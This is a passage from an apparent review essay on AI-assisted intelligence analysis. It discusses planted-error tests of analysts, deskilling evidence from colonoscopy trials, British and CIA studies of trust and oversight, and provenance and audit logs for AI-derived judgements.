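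Judging by Bono's figures, analysts catch more malicious emails if they also see the ones that the agent classifies as harmless. They caught 54 per cent of the malicious emails that it had wrongly put in that group. Bono nevertheless concludes that showing them the group has little benefit, because they will probably agree with the agent. If the agent finds 80 of 100 malicious emails, analysts who read only the emails it flags catch about 70. By the rates in the table, analysts who read everything would catch about 81, much the same as the 79 that people caught without AI. Catching the extra 11 takes a great deal of time, which may be justified for signs of war but not for ordinary phishing.

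The trial doesn't show why analysts paid less attention to those emails. The emails came late in the queue and carried a label, and the instructions said such labels were right 95 per cent of the time. Results on the planted errors from the group that got the order without the labels could have separated these causes, but Bono doesn't report them.

Checking for phishing emails is the closest of these tasks to intelligence triage. The queue is long, and the targets are rare and written to look harmless. An attacker who learns what the agent clears can send messages that no analyst will read. But an analyst can judge a phishing email by itself, whereas the cable about fresh blood means little until someone considers it alongside the tank movements.

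Checking whether published research can be reproduced involves more of that fitting together. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams doing this for quantitative social science. Teams that directed the AI did better than teams that followed it, but no better than teams without it.

### Planting items to find out what people miss

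Bono's planted verdicts resemble a method from airport security. Screening software adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener catches it, and then tells them it was a test. Real weapons are so rare that a screener might go years without seeing one, so the planted images give them something to find. They also make it possible to measure how often screeners miss weapons, since real weapons that get through go unrecorded.

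Intelligence triage has the same problem. In the earlier example, a classifier left one relevant item among about 9,800 rejected ones each week. An analyst who read 100 of the rejects every week would find a relevant one about once every two years, so it would be understandable if they began to skim. Planting one relevant item in each week's sample would give them about a hundred planted items to find for every real one. It would also provide an estimate of how often they miss relevant items. If they missed 20 of 50 planted items in a year, their miss rate would be about 40 per cent, give or take 14 points.

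Bono's trial is good evidence that planted errors can measure misses, because the planted errors exposed a weakness that the agent's real record would have hidden. The trial doesn't show that planted errors keep people alert, since every queue had the same number of them. Planted errors might also make people flag more of everything, which would raise *f* along with *r*.

In intelligence, a false item planted as a test can spread beyond it. At an airport, the fake gun is gone within seconds, when the bag leaves the scanner. Suppose a tester instead plants a cable saying that fresh blood has reached the field hospitals. Before anyone reveals the test, the analyst mentions the cable to a colleague, who puts the claim in a note to an allied service. The allied service then repeats it in its own report, which seems to confirm the cable. The tester can delete the cable, but that won't retract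 what the analyst told the colleague. If the recommender learns from clicks, it will also have learned from clicks on the false cable.

Tests could also delay real warnings. Once analysts know that some alarming cables are tests, they can easily assume the next one is too. If an analyst waits for the software to reveal that it was a test, and it wasn't, the warning could come too late to be useful.

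An agency can avoid most of this by never inventing a report. To test for errors of commission, it can alter an AI summary and leave the source unchanged. It could plant the fuel error this way, and the software would reveal the test as soon as the analyst accepted or rejected the figure, before any text could leave the tool. To test for omissions, it can move a real report that another analyst has already dealt with down the ranking. Nothing false enters the files, and nobody depends on the person being tested to find the report.

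Testing analysts on old cases in a separate system would be even safer. But they would know they were being tested, so the scores would measure how carefully they can read rather than how carefully they read in their normal work.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

A person can also miss something because they have lost the skill of finding it. The best evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

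Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI in colonoscopies. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, The Hospitalist reported. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

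The study was observational, so nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or not. It also covered only three months on each side, in one country. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season, a change in the patients and an existing trend as other possible explanations for the fall.

Workload is another possible explanation. After the AI was introduced, the doctors also did 734 examinations with it and found adenomas in 25.3 per cent, according to Healthcare in Europe (2025). If the published counts cover every examination, they were doing nearly three-quarters more than before, and hurried doctors find less. The detection rate with the AI was also lower than the rate without it three months earlier. Either the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help, or something else changed at the same time.

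In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors call their work "hypothesis-generating" and say trials must establish whether the effect is real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

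| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection without AI changed significantly. But the trial was small, and its results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not fall. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that three years of ordinary practice may have improved the doctors' skill anyway.

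The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI in the same months, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would be more a habit of waiting for AI to show them where to look than a loss of skill. This fits an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI.

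That would be little comfort to an agency, because its analysts will be in the same position as the participants in the Polish study. They will use AI summaries on most questions, then have to notice things for themselves on the one where an adversary has deceived the model.

The work in these studies resembles intelligence analysis in that it takes years of training, uses AI routinely and involves signs that are easy to miss, but it doesn't involve the same reasoning. Spotting a growth on a moving image takes a second, and that skill may fade at a different rate from the skill of noticing that a summary has extended a report about one brigade's fuel to six brigades.

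### Regular work without the AI

In a reply to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people put their attention elsewhere, and that losing practice is harmful only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well people do with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and colleagues call for such sessions for trainees in particular.

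The Norwegian results give a reason to start the sessions with beginners, although nobody in this exchange tested whether the sessions work. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, they did about as well as before, allowing for differences between patients, so the AI hadn't taught them much. A new analyst who learns the job from AI summaries could likewise look capable until the summaries are wrong.

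An agency would first have to decide which skills its analysts must keep. For most analysts, these probably include reading an intercept closely and thinking of hypotheses, but not translation or formatting. The agency could then use an independent-first workflow for perhaps one in ten of each analyst's questions, in which the analyst works from the raw reports and writes down the hypotheses and a probability before switching on the AI.

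Analysts will do some work more slowly or less well in sessions without the AI. Practising on closed cases avoids this risk to live work but is less realistic, and analysts may remember how the famous cases ended. Live questions without a noon deadline are a reasonable compromise.

A small office is unlikely to detect a decline in skill from its own figures. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28 to 22 per cent, an agency would need about 800 unaided cases from before the AI was introduced and 800 from after. It would have to pool results from many analysts and start before they have the tool, because it cannot collect a baseline afterwards. If it assigned the unaided sessions to a random half of its offices, it could also find out within a year or two whether the sessions preserve skill.

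## What analysts and agencies report from practice

Regular unaided sessions could show an agency that its analysts were finding less, but not why. Learning the reason requires observing analysts at work or interviewing them. These methods can show which checks analysts skip and what makes them abandon a tool. They are weaker evidence on whether a design helps people catch errors, because people judge this badly, as they did in Ghosh's experiment.

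### British defence scientists and the limits of experiments

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does research for the Ministry of Defence. Its scientists often get requests to automate parts of an analyst's job and then show whether the AI helped. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a short guide for non-specialists, describes how they tried to measure the AI's effect. Their measures included accuracy, speed, the proportion of an analyst's words that had intelligence value, heart rate, and questionnaires about workload and trust.

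The experiments were less useful than the scientists had hoped. Few military analysts are free to take part and getting permission takes a long time, so a test may not produce enough data for a statistically significant result. Often nobody knows the right answer either, or what would have happened if the commander had acted differently.

The scientists then watched intelligence experts using both old systems and new AI, talked to people at all levels and to analysts outside defence, and read widely. The guide doesn't give the number of people or explain how the scientists chose them. Some analysts felt as though they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius", but the guide doesn't report how many. Its description of the work isn't detailed enough for anyone to repeat it, so the guide is best read as advice from experienced researchers.

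The concern about small numbers is fair, but an agency can address it by asking each analyst for many short judgements. It would need about 390 planted errors with each interface to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in the share of planted errors caught. Forty analysts could provide that if each met ten errors with the old interface and ten with the new one, though differences between analysts could change the number needed.

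The lack of a right answer is a harder problem. Dstl compares the analyst to a sailor who has to find a secret beach and lands somewhere that might be it. The sailor's boss recommends more sleep and better glasses, which may be sensible but doesn't help the sailor find the beach. Similarly, telling analysts that they anchored on the AI's estimate doesn't tell them how likely an attack is.

Some experiments, however, do not require researchers to know the correct answer. For example, they could give analysts the same cables and randomly show each one an AI estimate of either 20 or 60 per cent. If those who see 20 settle on 30 and those who see 60 settle on 50, the AI's estimate has influenced their judgement, even if no one knows what the president intends. An experiment can also record which analysts opened the intercept.

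### Expert intuition and structured reasoning

Dstl defends expert intuition, drawing on research into how firefighters and surgeons decide under pressure. The psychologist Gary Klein found that such experts seldom compare options. They recognise a situation as similar to an earlier one, imagine what would happen if they acted as they did then, and go ahead if it seems likely to work. An analyst who has watched one army for ten years may likewise sense that an exercise looks wrong before being able to say why. Software that accepts only a mark in a matrix would give the analyst no way to record that suspicion.

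The guide also warns that constant talk of bias can turn an analyst's healthy scepticism into self-doubt. It rejects the idea, which it attributes to Heuer, that deliberate reasoning is superior to intuition. Heuer's structured techniques were meant to catch the mistakes of fast, intuitive thinking.

Strong evidence supports Heuer. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reported that statistical predictions were right more often than experts' predictions on questions with known answers. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites Meehl and three later works for the claim that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions. But those works mainly compare formulas with people, and a formula that beats an expert will not necessarily improve the expert's decisions. Vaccaro's syntheses are better evidence. They support the claim that people do better with such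 tools than alone, but not that the combination does better than the person or the tool, whichever is better alone.

How far to trust an expert's intuition depends largely on how the expert acquired it. Firefighters learn within minutes whether they judged a floor correctly. An analyst who has seen dozens of military exercises end may have learned what an ordinary one looks like, but has had few chances to learn how this president behaves before a war. Procedures should be tested too, and trials with analysts haven't shown that the analysis of competing hypotheses makes them more accurate. An agency can use an independent-first workflow without settling the argument between intuition and procedure. The analyst can record a hunch and whatever prompted it, then look for evidence against it.

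Dstl also objects to making analysts try to disprove every hypothesis, as Heuer's matrix does. Its example is a soldier who sees an enemy raise a gun and has no time to test alternatives. The objection is reasonable when time is that short, but an analyst with a week to assess six brigades has time to test them.

### Studying the work before changing it

Dstl recommends doing a cognitive task analysis before software is introduced. This is a study of the cues, expectations and decision points behind an expert's judgement. For example, an analyst might mention that they always check which unit a fuel figure refers to, because the neighbour's brigades report separately. A designer who knew this would make sure summaries included the unit's name. The study has to come early because analysts who have worked with summaries for a year may have forgotten what they used to check.

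The guide also suggests the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Analysts would fill it in before the AI is introduced, just after, and at intervals from then on. They would need a firm promise that nobody would use their answers to assess their performance.

A lower workload score is an improvement only if analysts catch as many errors as before, so an agency should measure both workload and errors caught. An analyst who approves the wrong fuel figure in ten seconds will report a very light workload. Dstl notes that people may get bored when a tool does too much for them, and may then describe their own experience inaccurately.

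Dstl favours testing tools with real users on messy problems and revising them repeatedly after feedback. It says users should help choose the measures of success, and that their opinions matter even when they misjudge their own performance. This is reasonable, because an analyst who distrusts a tool won't use it, however accurate it is. The guide claims that expensive systems around the world have been abandoned for this reason, but gives no examples. However, a tool can also become popular because it makes it easy to stop checking, and only a test with known errors would reveal that.

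Trials in real settings can include such a test. A developer could introduce a new display on randomly chosen days, alter a few AI summaries without changing the sources, then ask analysts why they missed any of the alterations. Comparing how many they missed with and without the display would show whether it helped, and the interviews might explain why.

### What people say about trust and effort

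For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022), Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper asked intelligence professionals about specific times they had gained or lost trust in an AI tool. They most often mentioned the tool's performance and whether they could understand its output. Most incidents involved more than one reason, and some reasons concerned other people, such as the tool's developers or those who used its output.

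Asking analysts about a specific occasion when they used AI usually produces more detail than asking whether they trust it. But people remember dramatic failures better than subtle ones, and analysts can't describe errors they never noticed. Higher trust isn't always an improvement. In the experiments on explanations, people often accepted more of the AI's wrong answers when its answers came with explanations.

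A larger survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, covers other office work. It collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 people who used it in their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. Respondents also said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer to the task.

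The survey can't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. They may have been confident because the task was easy, in which case less thought was appropriate. Self-reports are also a doubtful measure of thinking.

Managers' attitudes matter too, because they decide which tools analysts get. *AI The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, described analytic managers who had banned or severely limited generative AI, or allowed it only for narrow uses such as summarising documents. These managers doubted that it added much to the work of highly trained analysts, and had little legal and policy guidance on it. The report criticised this caution, arguing that the technology would soon be able to do far more than summarise. Within two years the CIA was planning the AI coworkers that GovExec described.

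The fuel error is a summarising error, so summarising may not be a safe place to start. A wrong summary early in the work can affect every later judgement, whereas an editor can challenge a bad paragraph in a draft.

### What senior officials wanted to know

Hughes and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how analysts should tell decision-makers about "AI-enriched" intelligence, meaning any intelligence derived partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for senior ministers and officials, commissioned the study with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

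Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election and received made-up results from an imaginary but technically plausible AI classifier. The exercise therefore shows what officials asked about AI, but not how well they would catch a real system's errors. Hughes and colleagues also warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

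The officials examined the AI's results much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. A minority asked how the system had been trained and tested, and how it had performed before. All the officials were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and wanted other evidence to support its results. They would have used the results to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision.

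Asking for corroboration makes sense only if it comes from a different source. Neither the original intercept nor a second AI that had read it could confirm that the officer on the line was telling the truth.

Officials were also more willing to trust AI to identify events than to explain their causes. Pfaff, the National Intelligence University researcher, similarly distinguishes questions of who, what, when and where from the more advanced questions of why, how and what next, citing RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An analyst can check an AI's answer to "which brigade?" more easily than its answer to "why now?". But an adversary may also find it easier to fake an event than a convincing motive, so answers about events deserve less trust when someone may be planting reports. The study left the vulnerability of AI to attack or tampering for later research.

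The officials' technical knowledge varied so much that those with expertise led the discussion and the others could not follow parts of it. One of the others said they hadn't felt confident enough to decide because "I know so little about AI."

Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend presenting information in layers. The assessment itself should make sense to a reader with no technical knowledge, and anyone should be able to ask for details about the system's performance and limits. For the brigades, the text might read: "This judgement relies partly on AI summaries of intercepts. An analyst checked the fuel figures against the originals." A technical annex could give the summariser's error rate and the kinds of intercept its developers had tested it on.

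Layers would keep the main text readable, but the exercise didn't compare them with any other format, so it can't show that they improve decisions. Most officials who need the annex may be the least likely to ask for it.

The study's method for reducing technical detail is more questionable. Analysts would reduce error rates and information about the training data to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then combine those two into one "statistical confidence" rating. This rating would help them choose the words for likelihood and analytic confidence. But it describes the model's past performance, so it would stay high even if a crucial intercept had been planted.

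The recommendations include training for both analysts and decision-makers. Britain's intelligence assessment academy would work out what analysts need to learn, and analysts would practise with models in simulations. Decision-makers would get basic briefings on AI, and experts would offer short optional briefings just before important meetings. The other recommendations include standard wording for describing AI's limits and formal accreditation of AI systems.

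*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, also calls for training. It argues that most analysts learn little about what AI outputs represent, and that they can learn to judge these outputs without knowing how to build or operate the tools. That is plausible, but the cadet study gives a reason to doubt that general knowledge is enough. Practice on errors made by the tool they use, with quick feedback, seems a better use of analysts' time than a general course, though this also needs testing.

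A few interviewees talked more directly about engagement. One worried that an AI would return an expected and convenient answer so quickly that people would pay less attention to other sources. Another wanted "meaningful bumps in the road", similar to cognitive forcing functions, so that people would question the machine's output. Participants also hoped that AI would let analysts consider more sources, since time pressure limits them to those that seem most relevant. Both the hope and the worry could come true if an analyst uses AI to search 10,000 reports instead of 100 but reads only the summary.

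### Proposals in the CIA's own journal

In 2025 and 2026, *Studies in Intelligence* published several articles on how analysis should change. The articles express their authors' opinions, not the official position of the CIA or the US government.

Pfaff argues that generative AI influences how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider before anyone writes a draft, and that it can do so again at every step. Junior analysts may also lose some of the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them to form judgements. This loss would be hard to see in the finished reports, since a new analyst's work might improve while they learned less.

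She makes five recommendations but cites no trial of any of them with analysts. Some have at least a related test:

| Recommendation | Related evidence |
|---|---|
| Mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts | No trial cited |
| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques | Trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses found no clear gain in accuracy |
| Use several AI models alongside human judgement | No trial cited |
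| Teach analysts about AI's limits | AI background didn't predict who followed wrong advice in the cadet study |
| Keep audit logs and review AI-related mistakes | No trial cited |

Recording dissent may have benefits that an accuracy trial would not measure. If one analyst believes the brigades will attack and the rest of the office thinks they are bluffing, the minister can learn from a recorded dissent that the evidence allows both readings. An AI that merges five drafts into one agreed text could easily remove that dissent. Using several models can protect against mistakes specific to one model, but not against a planted cable that they all read.

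If intelligence is a form of delegation, as Martin argues, AI adds another, from the analyst to a machine. A minister accepts the analyst's judgement partly because the analyst has expertise that the minister lacks. If the analyst can't check what the AI did, the minister is relying on the AI's expertise without having chosen to. An experiment couldn't settle this argument about responsibility, but it could measure how often analysts detect errors in the work they delegate.

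Other contributors worry more about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises it. He calls for investment and policy changes to transform how the agencies work. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes replacing the traditional intelligence cycle with a continuous exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time.

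They have a point about delay, since a warning that arrives after the attack is useless, however carefully checked. The Turing study likewise found that failing to use AI could cause analysts to miss important patterns. But a continuous process would make it harder to know when an analyst should record an independent judgement. If an AI updates an estimate that everyone can see with every cable, no analyst will have a chance to judge first. The software could hide the estimate from one analyst until they had recorded their own, while colleagues continued to use it.

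### Provenance records and audit logs

A provenance record shows where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. An audit log records who did what and when. Together, they could cover the mistaken fuel figure like this:

| Stage | What happened | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Intercept 14 gives the 3rd Brigade four days' fuel | The original words and how the agency obtained them |
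| Summary | An AI attributes the figure to the whole force | The model, its version, the prompt and the passage it used |
| Matrix | The analyst counts the figure against an attack | Whether the analyst had opened the intercept |
| Draft | An AI writes that an attack is unlikely, and the analyst edits the wording | The AI's text and the analyst's changes |
| Review | An editor approves the draft | The editor's questions and the answers |

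The record is most clearly useful after someone finds the mistake, because the agency can search for every assessment that used the summary and correct them all. Without it, the agency might correct the original report but leave the wrong figure in six others.

Record-keeping has to start with the data, because preparing data for an AI can remove information an analyst needs. Dstl gives the example of crime figures, which depend partly on whether a police officer records an offence or gives a verbal warning. A clean table of offences doesn't show that choice. Similarly, if a database stored "fuel: 4 days" without the brigade's name, even a perfect summariser couldn't tell which brigade the entry referred to.

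The Cipher Brief goes further and proposes making the searchable log, rather than the finished document, the main product of analysis. A minister with ten minutes still needs a short document, and participants in the Turing study generally thought this document would usually need to say only that AI had contributed. One interviewee warned that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give the tool too much weight. Pfaff wants AI and human contributions separated and the prompts described. An agency could meet both preferences by giving the minister one sentence about AI use and the editor the full record.

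However, marking the AI's sentences would miss some of its influence. An analyst might write every word but take the bluff hypothesis from a chatbot, the kind of early influence that worries Pfaff. A record of the analyst's hypotheses before opening the AI would show this influence more clearly than coloured text.

Analysts may also change their behaviour to suit the log. If managers rate analysts by how many sources they open, analysts will learn to open a source for two seconds and close it. An agency could let researchers study individual records but give managers only the totals for each office. It could not truthfully promise complete privacy, because investigators would still need access to individual records after a serious failure.

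Reviews should include successful assessments as well as failures. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 assessments in a year, 800 of them with AI, and 40 turn out to be wrong, including 30 that used AI. Reviewers who looked only at the failures might conclude that AI was to blame, but 3.75 per cent of the assessments with AI were wrong, compared with 5 per cent of those without. Even that comparison could mislead if analysts used AI mainly for easier questions, so the reviewers would need to compare assessments of similar difficulty.
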